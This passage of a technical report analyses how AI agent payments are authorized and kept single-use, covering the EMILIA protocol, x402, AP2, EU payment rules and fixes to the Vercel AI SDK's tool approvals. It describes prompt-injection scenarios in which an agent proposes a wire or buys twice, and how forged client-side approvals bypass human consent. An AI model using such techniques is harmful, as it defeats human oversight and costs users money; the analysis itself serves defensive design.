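7. The orchestrator combines the signatures with the record of use and enters the result in a log. This is the Trust Receipt.

The bundle serves as the token. In the strongest of the draft's three enforcement classes, the treasury system itself is the gate. The receipt is created after the decision and does not authorize any action.

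The canonical form follows the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard that fixes field order and number formatting but leaves text unchanged. The amount is written as text, so "2400000.00" and "2400000" produce different hashes. In CapLease, an equivalent call that the gate failed to recognise could get a second authorization under the same confirmation. In EMILIA, the signatures cover only one hash, so a call with the other spelling fails the check, and the firm loses time but no money. Schrock also requires every implementation to reject JSON that two programs might read differently. For example, if a document lists "amount" twice, one program may keep the first value and another the last.

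The signature uses WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys and security keys. The private key stays in the approver's device, so the orchestrator can't sign for the controller, although the orchestrator decides what to send to whom. Where WebAuthn is impractical, the draft allows a key held in ordinary software. It also has a label for older systems in which the operator logs the approver in and then signs on the approver's behalf. Verifiers should treat such a signature as the operator's own assertion. Approvers also sign refusals, so nobody can later pass off a refusal as a missing answer.

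A valid signature must also belong to the right person. An Approver Directory records which key belongs to which approver, and the firm should sign the directory with its own key. Otherwise, an operator with sole control of the directory could enroll its own key under the controller's name and use it to approve the wire. A receipt can show that the key enrolled for the controller signed this wire, but the protocol doesn't verify who is behind a directory entry, so the firm has to vouch for the controller's identity.

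### Why signatures need a shared value as well as nonces

Each context has its own nonce of at least 128 random bits, which identifies that one signature. All contexts for the same attempt also share a second random value of at least 128 bits, called the authorization instance. CapLease uses this term differently, for the action, the confirmation and the budget together.

The shared value is needed because two valid signatures don't always mean that two people made a joint decision. Suppose the controller signs at 17:24 and the treasurer refuses. The orchestrator opens a second round of approval for the same Action Object at 17:28. This time the treasurer signs after receiving an explanation, but the controller refuses after hearing that the beneficiary's account looks suspicious. An attacker then combines the controller's signature from the first round with the treasurer's from the second.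 Both signatures are genuine and unexpired, cover the same wire, and have distinct, unused nonces, even though the controller and treasurer never agreed at the same time.

With the shared value, the two contexts carry different authorization instances, and the treasury system refuses the combination. The attacker can't replace the value, because each signature covers it. This works only if the orchestrator can't influence the value, since a dishonest orchestrator could give both rounds the same one. Schrock therefore has the treasury system, or a component it trusts, generate the value and register it for the attempt. The gate later compares the signed value with the registered one.

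The consumption store uses the same value as its key. Suppose a policy requires any two of three approvers, and all three sign. The controller and the treasurer form one valid pair, and the treasurer and the finance director form another. If the store recorded only the controller's nonce, the second pair would still count as unused and the wire could be sent again. The store records the authorization instance instead, so once one pair has been used, no other pair can authorize the same wire.

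### Satisfied, refused or indeterminate

The treasury system goes through eleven steps before it accepts a bundle. It recomputes the hashes, compares the authorization instance with the registered one, verifies the signatures against the directory, and checks the time and the audience. The approvers must be the ones that current policy selects for this wire, because an attacker could otherwise look for two enrolled people who are willing to sign and present their genuine signatures. The agent that proposed the wire can't be an approver. Finally, the treasury system evaluates its policy again, and if the firm has changed the rules since the approvers signed, the old signatures no longer count.

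The outcome is one of three results:

| Result | When it applies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SATISFIED | The evidence meets every requirement | Both signatures match the proposed wire |
| REFUSE | Something definitely fails to match | The call names another amount |
| INDETERMINATE | A required input is unavailable | The revocation service doesn't answer |

SATISFIED means that the human evidence is in order, but the authorization server still decides whether to grant permission. If the server issues a grant, which is a permission in its own format, it must tie the bundle to that one grant in a single indivisible step. Presenting the bundle again may return the same grant but must not create a second.

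When the revocation service does not respond, the treasury system reports INDETERMINATE rather than acceptance or refusal. If it treated the missing response as confirmation that the key had not been revoked, an attacker with a stolen key could pass the check by blocking the service. If it reported a refusal, the approvers might start over unnecessarily, even though nobody has found a fault in the approval. The treasury system can safely query the service again while the bundle is still valid.

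Sending the wire again is different because, if the missing answer is the bank's, the $2.4 million may already be on its way, and the valid bundle contains no information about that. Schrock writes that a bundle does not give permission to retry an action whose effect is uncertain, and requires implementers to publish and pass a test in which a timeout leads to neither blind execution nor blind retry. Schrock explains in the companion draft on spending budgets that a signed token alone can't distinguish an operation that never took effect from one whose outcome is unknown. Recovery then depends on the bank's idempotency key, as it does in CapLease.

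### Using up the approval

An authorization attempt moves through a short series of states:

| State | What it means for the wire | What can follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REQUESTED or PARTIALLY_APPROVED | Signatures are still missing | More signatures, a denial or expiry |
| APPROVED | Both approvers have signed | Use or expiry |
| COMMITTED | The gate has used the approval | Nothing |
| DENIED | An approver has refused | Nothing |
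| EXPIRED | The 15 minutes have run out | Nothing |

COMMITTED, DENIED and EXPIRED are terminal, meaning no step leads out of them. Under the ConsumeOnce rule, an authorization instance enters a terminal state at most once, and the gate must reject a second presentation as a replay. Enforcing this rule for simultaneous presentations again requires atomic insertion into the store. Other rules forbid an agent from approving its own action and forbid any route to COMMITTED that skips the earlier states.

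COMMITTED describes the approval and doesn't prove that the money moved. The EMILIA sequence has no counterpart to CapLease's Prepared state, so recovery after a crash depends on records outside the receipt.

The rules stop the automatic reissue that produced the second $500 payment in the CapLease experiments. If the agent never hears back and requests the wire again, the new attempt gets a new authorization instance. The old signatures don't cover it, so the controller and the treasurer have to sign again. Preventing a duplicate payment then depends on their noticing that they have already approved this one. The two Action Objects may differ only in request time. A firm could reduce the risk of a duplicate by showing approvers recent wires to the same beneficiary, or by having the treasury system attach the same idempotency key to both attempts.

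### What an offline receipt can't show

The receipt is for people outside the firm, such as an auditor or the other party to a dispute. An auditor who has the log's public key and a trusted copy of either the approvers' keys or the directory's root hash can check the receipt offline. The auditor recomputes the hashes, verifies both signatures, confirms that two different people signed and that neither was the initiator, and checks that the signing and the use fell within the 15 minutes. Schrock allows only public-key signatures here, because an auditor who could verify a MAC could also forge one.

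The receipt also contains proof that it was in the log. The log is a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root hash covers every entry. To prove an entry is in the log, the receipt includes only the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, about 17 for the 90,210 entries in the draft's example. The log's operator signs the root. An attacker might submit an empty list of neighbouring hashes and a forged root equal to the entry's own hash, so verifiers must reject an empty list unless the log has exactly one entry.

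None of this can prove that the approval took effect only once. Suppose the firm runs a treasury gateway in New York and a backup gateway in Frankfurt. Both accept approvals for the same audience and can look up the registered authorization instance, but each keeps its own consumption store.

1. The orchestrator sends the bundle to New York. The gateway finds the instance unused, marks it and releases $2.4 million.
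2. Somebody sends a copy of the bundle to Frankfurt before it expires. That gateway also finds the instance unused in its own store, marks it and releases another $2.4 million.
3. The auditor receives the New York receipt. The signatures, the times and the log proof are all in order.

The receipt is genuine, but it would be identical if Frankfurt had never seen the bundle, so the auditor would have to know about Frankfurt and ask for its records to find the second wire. An auditor with both receipts would see the same authorization instance in each, but only after both payments. Preventing the second payment requires either a shared store for the two gateways or separate audiences so that a bundle for New York fails in Frankfurt.

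Schrock states this limit and confines ConsumeOnce to executors that share one atomic store. In the 6 July version, Schrock still promised that a verifier could confirm fully offline that an authorized human had approved an action exactly once. Schrock restricted the claim in the next version, published later that month. On its website, EMILIA Protocol advertises that an authorization "can be consumed exactly once — never replayed" without mentioning the shared store. A buyer relying on that sentence could set up New York and Frankfurt as in the example.

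Offline checks have other limits. If the firm revokes the controller's key an hour after the wire, the receipt still verifies, because it is evidence only about the moment of use. A dishonest log operator could also show different trees to different people. To detect this, independent parties have to compare signed roots or countersign them, and several servers under one operator don't count as independent.

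Backdating is harder to rule out. Someone who steals the controller's key in October can sign a context dated June, and the signature will look just like one the controller made in June. To detect this, the auditor needs outside evidence of the order of events, such as a signed log root that another party accepted before the theft. If the auditor requires such evidence and it is missing, the result should again be INDETERMINATE.

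### What the formal models prove

Schrock describes models of the protocol in three formal languages, TLA+, Alloy and Tamarin, and reports the results. TLA+ describes a system as states and the steps between them, and its checker searches the reachable states for one that breaks a rule. Alloy looks for small arrangements of objects that violate a constraint. Tamarin is a prover for security protocols that assumes an attacker can read, block and alter messages.

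Within the modelled system, the TLA+ and Alloy models rule out replay, self-approval, commitment with too few signatures and any bypass of the required steps. A separate Alloy model of approver groups shows that neither one person nor one key can fill two places. The largest Tamarin model follows a single history from the signed request and two approvals through revocation and consumption to execution. Tamarin verified ten properties of this model, including that each execution matches its own act of consumption.

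Schrock removed individual protections and used Tamarin to search for attacks. With consumption removed, Tamarin found that an attacker could present the same receipt again and get a second execution. This shows formally why a nonce needs a store to prevent replay. When the verifier no longer had to use one exact view of the authority registry, Tamarin found an attack that used an outdated view or one that differed from the view shown to others.

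The Tamarin proof shows that consuming an approval is enough to prevent a second execution if a working store exists. The model creates one authorization fact for each registered action, and the execution rule removes that fact, so the rule can't fire twice. Schrock could have told the prover to ignore every history with two executions, but that would have assumed the conclusion. The model still assumes a shared, indivisible store, because the fact vanishes everywhere at once. If New York and Frankfurt each had their own store, there would be two facts, and the result would no longer hold. Engineers still have to provide the store that the proof assumes.

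According to its website, EMILIA Protocol has 26 theorems in TLA+ and 35 facts and 15 assertions in Alloy, and the checks run on every change to the code. Alloy treats facts as assumptions and tests only the 15 assertions. Rerunning the same checks catches mistakes in later edits but doesn't widen what they cover.

The models leave out much of the wire's path. Schrock says the TLA+ and Alloy models don't yet cover the Approver Directory, the log's signed roots or the link between the WebAuthn signature and the context. The Tamarin analysis treats signatures as unbreakable and leaves out arithmetic on amounts, errors in reading JSON, inaccurate clocks and collusion between approvers. It also can't show that the bank executes the wire only once. A smaller Tamarin model covers approval by exactly two out of two approvers, as in the example, but not by two out of three.

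The software is less mature than the proofs might suggest. Verifiers in JavaScript, Python and Go agree on the published test cases, but all three are in one repository. A separately written Rust verifier passed 164 test cases on 11 July 2026, almost a month before the bundle format existed. The bundle format has one verifier, with 27 generated test cases. The helper code that ties a bundle to a grant only simulates the indivisible step and doesn't supply a durable store, so an operator who adopts the protocol has to build the part that prevents a second $2.4 million payment.

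### When the screen shows a different transfer

Schrock considers the most serious risk to be that an approver signs one action while believing it to be another. The controller's screen might show a payment to a regular supplier while the Action Object names an attacker's account. The controller signs, and every later check succeeds because the signature covers the Action Object and nobody has altered it since. Limiting the approval to a single use doesn't help, because the first use sends the money to the attacker.

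The basic remedy is for the signing device to build its display from the exact Action Object that it hashes, never from a separate description. For high-value actions, the firm must also register the display template and include it in the policy hash, so that the approver's signature covers the rule for turning data into text. Above a threshold that the firm sets, the amount and the beneficiary must also appear on a second surface that the orchestrator's operator doesn't control. For example, the treasury system could send them to the controller's phone over a separate channel.

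In the example, the Action Object contains only a hash of the beneficiary's account number, to keep the number private, and nobody can recognise a supplier from a hash. The basic remedy therefore requires the device to get the readable account number from somewhere else and check that its hash matches the one in the Action Object. If the device skips that check, the approver is again trusting a separate description.

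A verifier that wasn't present at the signing can't tell whether the device followed these rules. Earlier versions of the draft claimed that the receipt proved that the display was faithful. Schrock credits Arun Thallapelly, who wrote a related draft called OASNT, with observing that nobody can check this afterwards unless the evidence establishes what text the device displayed. Version 10 replaced the claim with an optional check. The context can now include a hash of what the device displayed, which the approver signs with everything else. In one variant, the verifier rebuilds the display from the Action Object, compares the hashes, and checks a statement that the signing software signed with a key the verifier already trusts. The verifier refuses if the evidence is missing, doesn't match or comes from an untrusted source.

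This catches software that records one display text and signs for a different action. It doesn't catch a compromised device that records the correct text and shows something else, since the evidence comes from the same device. The second surface helps more against that attack, because the attacker has to control both surfaces. Schrock accepts that some risk remains without display hardware that the operator can't influence. Even a perfect display wouldn't prove that the controller read the text.

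The agent can also show the approver a reason for its request, in up to 280 characters. A prompt injection can make the agent give a particular reason as easily as it can make the agent propose the wire transfer. Devices must show the reason as plain text, label it as the agent's unverified claim and keep it apart from the transfer details. The policy software must not relax any requirement because of it.

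To discourage approvers from signing out of habit, Schrock recommends reserving human signatures for rare, high-risk actions. The draft also advises firms to watch for signatures that arrive within seconds and for approvers who never refuse, and to run drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the display and the action differ. It reports no results from such drills. How often a controller would notice the wrong beneficiary has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from any of the formal models.

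### Replay in the Delegation Receipt Protocol

*Agent Delegation Receipts* (Nelson, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from the company Authproof, covers replay for a broader kind of approval. Its Delegation Receipt Protocol uses the word "receipt" for what this report calls a token. The user signs the receipt in advance to permit a range of operations during a time window, so the agent may need it for many actions and there is no single use to record. The replay check keeps a list of receipt identifiers for each session, but the draft describes the check in conflicting ways. In the pseudocode, the check refuses any second presentation in a session, which taken literally would stop the agent at its second action. In the explanation, it refuses only simultaneous presentations, which would let the agent make the $500 payment twice in a row. In a summary, it depends on a nonce, although the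 receipt schema has no such field. Under all three descriptions, a receipt reused in a new session within its time window passes the replay check, and the log reveals the reuse only afterwards. Nelson recommends adding a short-lived nonce to each action, but the cache for those nonces also belongs to a single session. Scope limits, expiry and revocation can contain the damage from a replayed receipt, but for a payment that must happen only once, an operator would still need a durable record like EMILIA's at the place where the payment happens.

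## Single-use payment authorizations: x402, AP2 and European payment rules

An operator who adopts EMILIA has to build the shared consumption store, but some payment systems already run on one: a blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers. A smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain, can mark an authorization as used and move the money in the same step. The x402 protocol lets software pay for web requests this way. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported total of more than 75 million x402 transactions within a recent 30-day period.

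### How x402 pays for a web request

The name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". Suppose the agent wants a $5 credit report on the supplier before it pays the invoice:

1. The agent requests the report from the seller's server.
2. The server answers with code 402 and its payment requirements, which include the price, the address to pay and a time limit.
3. The agent's software signs a payment authorization and repeats the request with the authorization attached.
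4. The server has the authorization verified, usually by a facilitator, a service that checks payments and submits them to the blockchain.
5. The facilitator submits the authorization, and the server returns the report.

The money is usually USDC, a digital token that the company Circle issues and keeps at the value of one dollar. The authorization can follow EIP-3009, an Ethereum standard under which the payer only signs and somebody else submits the transfer. It has six fields:

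| Field | Meaning | Value for the credit report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| from | Payer | The agent's wallet |
| to | Payee | The seller's address |
| value | Amount in the token's smallest unit | 5000000, since USDC has six decimal places |
| validAfter | Start of validity | 11:59:59 |
| validBefore | End of validity | 12:01:00 |
| nonce | 32 random bytes | 0x3a… |

The times follow the defaults of FluxaPay, a payment company whose software opens the window one second before signing and closes it 60 seconds after.

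The USDC contract keeps a record of used nonces for each payer, and anybody can check whether a nonce is in it. When the facilitator submits the authorization, the contract checks the signature, the time and the nonce, marks the nonce as used and moves the $5. If the wallet has too little money, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, including the mark, so a failed transfer doesn't use up the authorization. The checks, the mark and the transfer therefore form the indivisible step inside the target system that Santos-Grueiro asks for. This also removes the problem of two gateways with separate stores, because the blockchain puts all transactions in one order.

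### One chain and one contract

None of the six fields names the currency or the ledger. The signature covers these through the signing domain, a second group of values. For USDC on a blockchain called Base, FluxaPay gives this domain:

```
name                USD Coin
version             2
chainId             8453
verifyingContract   0x833589fCD6eDb6E08f4c7C32D4f71b54bdA02913
```

The payer's software hashes the domain to a value D and the six fields to a value M, and signs a hash of the two together:

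digest = keccak256(0x1901 ‖ D ‖ M)

Here keccak256 is Ethereum's usual hash function, 0x1901 is a fixed pair of bytes that marks the format, and ‖ joins values end to end. The contract computes D from its own address and chain.

The $5 authorization fails if somebody copies it to the USDC contract on Ethereum's main network, whose chainId is 1. That contract keeps its own record of nonces, in which 0x3a… is unused, but it computes a different D and so a different digest, and the signature no longer matches the payer. The same happens at any other token contract on Base. The domain therefore serves the same purpose as the audience field in an approval token. Mistakes in the domain stop the payment, and Circle warns developers that a wrong chain ID makes the signature fail silently.

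### Two nonces, two payments

The contract's record protects against a repeated authorization but has no information about purchases. The credit report shows the difference:

1. At 12:00:00 the agent signs authorization A with nonce 0x3a… and sends it with the request.
2. The facilitator submits A. The contract marks 0x3a… as used and moves $5 to the seller, but the server's response gets lost.
3. The agent sends A again. The contract refuses it because the nonce is in the record.
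4. The agent's software treats the purchase as failed and signs authorization B for the same seller and the same $5, with the new nonce 0x91….
5. The contract finds 0x91… unused and moves another $5.

The seller now has $10 for one report. If the user approved only one purchase, the second payment is a semantic replay, which the ledger can't detect. EIP-3009 uses random nonces instead of a counter so that a payer can have many authorizations outstanding at once, as Eco, a stablecoin company, explains. The version 2 specification of x402 puts client-side budget management and session handling out of scope, so the buyer's software has to record that B is a second attempt at A.

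That software has better ways to recover than a bank customer usually has. It can safely send A again, because A can pay at most once. The agent can also wait. Li's proof that checking the account history can't rule out a duplicate depends on a request that may arrive arbitrarily late, but validBefore limits how late A can be used. Once the blockchain has irreversibly passed 12:01:00, if the nonce 0x3a… is still unused, A will never pay and the agent can sign B. To avoid waiting, the agent can cancel A by its nonce, which the software library Brane supports. If the payment reaches the contract before the cancellation, the cancellation fails, and the agent learns that it has already paid.

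Getting the report is harder, because a server that receives A again after settlement finds the nonce used and answers with another 402 unless it has kept its own record of the order. The agent has then paid without receiving the report, and signing B appears to be the only way to get it. A seller can prevent this by storing each order under its payment nonce and returning the stored report when the same buyer retries.

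### Between verification and settlement

Under x402's *Exact Scheme*, which covers fixed prices, the verifier checks the signature, the payer's balance, the amount, the time window, the nonce, and the contract and chain. It then simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed. These checks don't change the ledger, so the nonce stays unused until settlement, when the facilitator submits the transfer.

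In the default flow, the server verifies the payment, does the work and only then settles. A buyer can exploit the interval by sending authorization A with 100 requests at once. All 100 pass verification because nobody has settled A yet. One settlement then succeeds and 99 fail. If the server hands out each report before it settles, the buyer gets 100 reports for $5. If it holds each report until settlement succeeds, the buyer gets only one, but the server has still done the work 100 times. That matters when the work has an effect of its own, such as sending a text message.

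*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes a live test in which a server granted access 248 times for one payment, and attributes this to missing idempotency and binding. The number depends as much on how many requests the testers sent as on the server, since a server with this flaw has no natural limit. The contract worked correctly throughout and took one payment. The consumption store protects only the effect it records, which here was the payment. The server granted access to the report separately and kept no such record.

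A seller can close the gap by atomically reserving the nonce in a database that all its servers share before it starts work. It can also settle the payment first, which the x402 documentation calls the "upfront" flow. The "exact" scheme supports this flow on all networks, but the server has to opt in for each route. The schemes for charges up to a maximum and for batch settlement support only the default flow. Settling first also moves a risk to the buyer, who has already paid if the server then crashes.

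Even without an attacker, a seller that delivers before settlement may never get paid. A wallet with $8 can sign a $5 authorization for each of two sellers, and both pass the balance check if neither has settled. An authorization may also expire after 60 seconds when the work takes 70.

A third party can also interfere with settlement, because anyone who has seen an ordinary EIP-3009 transfer authorization can submit it. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* describes a preemption attack on a test network in which the payment went through but the buyer received another 402 and no service. EIP-3009 has another function, receiveWithAuthorization, that accepts a submission only from the payee. Eco presents it as the protection against this kind of front-running.

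Even a submitted payment may not be final, because a blockchain can drop a transaction it has only recently accepted. Jiang and colleagues modelled one such case, involving x402 payments on the Cardano blockchain, in Tamarin, the prover that Schrock used for EMILIA. On Cardano, the facilitator may report the status "mempool", meaning that the transaction is still waiting for confirmation. The specification warns that such a transaction can be rolled back, yet it only recommends waiting for confirmation. Tamarin found that the server could therefore deliver and the payment then disappear. When Jiang and colleagues changed the model so that "mempool" could not trigger delivery, Tamarin proved that every delivery followed a confirmation, and normal purchases still worked.

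Jiang and colleagues define a property called "Single Payment, Single Effect", under which a credential or nonce causes at most one economic or service effect. They tested this and 17 other properties on x402, AP2 and two other protocols in 86 cases, of which 46 reproduced known or calibration cases and 40 were new findings. They confirmed ten representative findings with attack code, tests of software interfaces or executable traces. The other results concern what the specifications permit and don't show that any deployed server behaves that way. Some details remain unpublished because the protocols' developers were still investigating or fixing the problems.

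### What the $5 was for

The authorization specifies the seller and the price but not the credit report. In version 1 of x402, the server's payment requirements included the resource, but the buyer's EIP-3009 signature doesn't cover that field. Fireblocks, which makes wallet software, lists the same six signed fields for version 2. If the seller offers another report for $5 at the same address, authorization A is valid for either. Somebody who intercepts A before settlement could attach it to their own request, and the contract would accept it.

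The ledger doesn't help in a later dispute either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents on blockchains, found that an x402 payment looks the same on the ledger as any other authorized USDC transfer of this type. The ledger doesn't record the web request or the facilitator's part in it. The buyer can prove that $5 went to the seller, but needs other evidence to prove what the payment was for.

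A buyer and seller could close this gap without changing the contract, which accepts any 32 bytes as a nonce. The buyer would hash the web address, the contents of the request and a random value, and use the result as the nonce. The server would recompute the hash and refuse the authorization if the nonce didn't match. The contract can't perform this check, so the method only works if the server does.

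### Open and closed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does tie a payment to a particular purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The launch version had separate mandates for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. Version 0.2 has two kinds, a Checkout Mandate that specifies to the merchant what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate that specifies to the payment side what the agent may pay. Work on the standard now continues in the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

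Each mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate covers one finished checkout. If the user is present, they approve that checkout on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. If the user will be away, they sign an open mandate that sets limits, and the agent later signs a closed mandate within those limits.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent buying limited-edition sneakers. The user signs an open Payment Mandate that lets the agent spend up to $200 at one merchant within an hour. The mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief without the matching private key can't use it. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs the checkout. The agent then signs a closed Payment Mandate with the amount, the merchant, the card and a hash of the signed checkout. It also includes an audience, a nonce and a hash of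 the open mandate. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, checks the mandates and releases a payment token for the purchase.

The hash of the checkout ties the Payment Mandate to one order, which the six fields of EIP-3009 can't do. If an attacker moves the Payment Mandate to a different order, the hash no longer matches. The merchant must also compare the hash in the Checkout Mandate with its latest version of the checkout, so an old mandate fails if the cart has changed since.

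Preventing a second use is mostly the agent's job. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and the accompanying security notes divide the duties like this:

| Party | Duties that bear on repeated use |
| --- | --- |
| Shopping agent | Must not present an open mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt |
| Credential provider and network | Must check the mandate's limits; may reject overlapping mandates |
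| Merchant's payment processor | Must check that the payment token fits the checkout; may reject overlapping mandates |
| Merchant | Must check the Checkout Mandate against its own checkout and return a signed receipt |

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes how, after a successful purchase, the agent stores the open mandate, the closed mandate and the receipt together. The agent also narrows the open mandate, often so far that it can't present that mandate again. The agent therefore ordinarily keeps the record of used mandates. AP2's verification steps don't require any verifier to record that it has seen a one-time mandate. They leave the processing of the signature chain to a separate individual draft and don't specify who should record the nonce in the examples.

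This is an awkward place for the store because AP2 is also designed on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection and that every agent is a potential attacker. The documentation addresses this by splitting the shopping agent into ordinary software and a language model. The software holds the agent's key, checks each closed mandate before signing, and protects the receipts from the model. If the developer builds it that way, the software is a gate with a consumption store. But the security notes assign the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning the model, which is least able to guarantee it. A merchant who receives a valid signature can't tell which part of the agent made the decision to sign.

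Suppose the user's open mandates allow the sneakers from either of two merchants and payment from either a card or a bank account, each with its own credential provider. A prompt injection gets the agent to buy twice:

1. The agent closes the mandates for a $199 checkout at the first merchant and pays through the first provider.
2. It closes the same open mandates for a $199 checkout at the second merchant and pays through the second provider.
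3. Each party finds valid signatures, a permitted merchant and an amount below $200.

The user has paid $398 for two pairs. The agent broke its rule, but no other party failed a mandatory check, and neither provider would see the other's payment even if both kept records. Someone who brings the closed mandates together can prove the misuse afterwards.

A provider that wants to refuse reuse should key its record to an identifier for the part of the open mandate that the user signed, because that part stays the same. The closed mandate's hash of the open one is unsuitable because, in the underlying credential format, it also covers whichever parts of the open mandate the agent has chosen to reveal. An agent that reveals the first merchant in one purchase and the second in another produces two different hashes from one open mandate.

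AP2 is stricter about mandates for repeated purchases. An open Payment Mandate may allow, for example, one payment a month up to twelve times, or a total budget of $1,000. Whoever evaluates these limits must track earlier uses and add each approved amount to the running total. Credential providers and networks therefore need a durable record for recurring mandates, although they may do without one for a single purchase. The limit on line items does not require tracking earlier uses, but according to the documentation, a future version that splits one mandate over several checkouts will have to prevent duplicate orders.

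If the provider has paid but its receipt never arrives, the agent may not present the open mandate again, because it has not received a rejection. Following this rule prevents a second payment, but the purchase stalls until the agent learns the outcome another way.

Developers can combine the two protocols, and in one of AP2's code samples the agent pays through x402 while the user is away. The mandate identifies the purchase, and the token contract records the payment. The contract records nonces, not mandates, so two closed mandates with two random nonces would both get paid. If the software that signs the transfer hashed the part of the open mandate that the user signed to produce the nonce, the contract would refuse a second payment under that mandate from the same wallet. Recurring mandates would also need a counter in the hash.

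### Single-use codes in European payment law

EU law specifies who must refuse a repeated authorization for many ordinary electronic payments. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 sets out how banks and other payment service providers must authenticate their customers. When a customer starts an electronic payment, the provider generally must use two independent elements from three categories: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint).

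Under Article 4, this authentication produces an authentication code, and the provider may accept the code only once. The code must be impossible to forge or to derive from an earlier one. The recitals also mention digital signatures, so the code can be a signature from a banking app rather than a number that the customer types.

Article 5 adds what payment firms call dynamic linking for remote payments, such as website purchases. The provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The provider must also protect the authenticity and integrity of what the payer sees, which addresses the display problem that Schrock considers most serious for EMILIA.

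For the $500 transfer, the user's banking app shows $500 and the supplier's name, and the user confirms with a fingerprint. The bank must not accept the resulting code for $5,000, for another payee or for a second transfer. To comply, it needs a reliable way to recognise a code it has already accepted, and it controls the account the money leaves. AP2 lets the credential provider choose whether to refuse a reused one-time mandate, whereas Article 4 requires the payment provider to refuse a reused code.

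The articles don't guarantee one payment per debt. A user who authenticates again after a lost confirmation produces a new code, which the bank may accept, as with a second round of signatures in EMILIA. Article 5 also doesn't require the code to cover the payment reference, so a code for $500 to the supplier doesn't have to identify the invoice.

Articles 4 and 5 have applied since 14 September 2019. A 2022 amendment on access to account information left them unchanged. The EU is replacing their parent law, the second Payment Services Directive. The European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. The Commission's original proposal would apply the regulation 18 months after entry into force, and on that timetable the 2018 rules still govern payments in October 2026. The European Banking Authority is to draft new technical standards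 under the regulation, so the wording of both articles may change.

These rules fit AP2's flow with the user present, in which the user sees the final amount and merchant before signing, but they fit open mandates poorly. A user who allows up to $200 at either of two merchants hasn't yet agreed to a specific amount and payee, so an authentication code generated at that point can't be specific to them. The provider needs an exemption, a different legal basis such as a payment that the merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, or a new authentication once the agent has found the sneakers. AP2 supports the last option by letting a merchant or credential provider return an error that brings the user back to approve the closed mandates.

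Article 16 lets a provider skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, as long as the payments since the last authentication stay within €100 in total or five in number. The $5 credit report would qualify if an agent bought it through an ordinary payment account. Whether the rules apply to an x402 payment depends on who makes it. EU law treats tokens pegged to a single official currency as electronic money, so a firm that moves USDC for its customers may have to follow the rules. But the rules apply to payment service providers, and an agent that signs with its own wallet key may have no provider between it and the contract.

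## Repairs to agent frameworks that trusted supplied approvals and tool calls

Under the European rules, the bank checks each authentication code itself and must refuse one it has already accepted. Many agent developers leave the equivalent check to a framework, a code library that calls the model, runs its tools and pauses when a tool needs a person's approval. Between June and August 2026, Vercel, Google and Amazon announced repairs to frameworks that had run tools based on data the requester could have written.

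### How an agent pauses and resumes

Vercel's AI SDK is a library for building AI applications. By default it runs a tool as soon as the model calls it, but a developer can mark the payment tool as needing a user's approval. Under the procedure in AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, the $500 transfer then takes two requests to the application's server:

1. The user's browser sends the instruction to pay the supplier, and the model proposes a call to the payment tool.
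2. The library doesn't run the tool. It returns an approval request with an identifier, and the server's work ends for now.
3. The browser shows the transfer and a button. When the user clicks, the browser adds an approval response to the conversation.
4. The browser sends the whole conversation back. The server finds the proposed call and the response in it, runs the payment tool and gives the result to the model.

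The user may take an hour over step 3, and in the standard chat setup the server stores nothing in the meantime. It rebuilds the conversation from whatever the browser sends. This suits hosting services where a different short-lived machine may handle each request.

The model needs the history as context because it keeps no state between calls. The server makes a mistake if it also treats the history as evidence of what happened. Whoever sends the request labels each message with an author, such as the user, the model or a tool. So even if the history contains a tool call labeled as the model's and an approval for it, the model may never have proposed the call and the server may never have asked for approval.

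The harm a false approval can do depends on who was supposed to approve. If the person at the browser is also the approver, a false approval skips only that person's own click, though it may still run a call that the model never proposed. If an employee's payments need a manager's consent, the employee can use a false approval to make payments without it.

### Three checks on a resumed approval

Until June 2026, the AI SDK ran approved calls from the client's messages without checking their arguments again or asking whether the tool needed approval at all. Version 6.0.202 added three checks, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202*. For the payment tool they work like this:

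| Check on resumption | What it refuses | What it can still let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments against the tool's schema | A transfer with no recipient, or with a word as the amount | A well-formed transfer that nobody approved |
| Approval policy, evaluated again | A transfer that the policy now forbids | A transfer that needs a person's consent, with consent that nobody gave |
| Message authentication code, if the developer sets a secret | A transfer that the server never submitted for approval, or one with changed arguments | A genuine approval presented again |

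The schema is the developer's description of valid arguments. The policy can be a function that uses the call and data held on the server. In Vercel's example, the policy blocks payments by non-administrators, runs administrators' payments of up to $1,000 immediately, and sends larger ones to a person for approval. Because the server evaluates the policy again on resumption, if a firm bans payments at 12:05, that also stops a transfer the user approved at 12:00. A denial under the server's policy overrides even an approval with a valid code.

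Only the third check ties the approval to something the server did. The server computes an HMAC over the details of each approval request it issues, and verifies the HMAC when the approval comes back. The developer has to turn this on by setting a secret, through an option whose name still begins with "experimental". Socket's *@ai-sdk/provider-utils*, a package-inspection company's comparison of two releases, confirms that the signature field is present only when the developer has set the secret. Vercel warns that without the secret, a client can still bypass human approval with a well-formed call. Developers who installed the June release but didn't set a secret therefore still had the most important gap.

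Even with the secret, the code covers only the server's approval request, not the user's answer. The browser writes that answer, which contains little more than the approval's identifier and the word "true". A valid code shows that the server requested approval for this transfer, but not who clicked the button. If a manager has to approve, the application must check for itself that the answer came from the manager. EMILIA solves this by having the approver sign.

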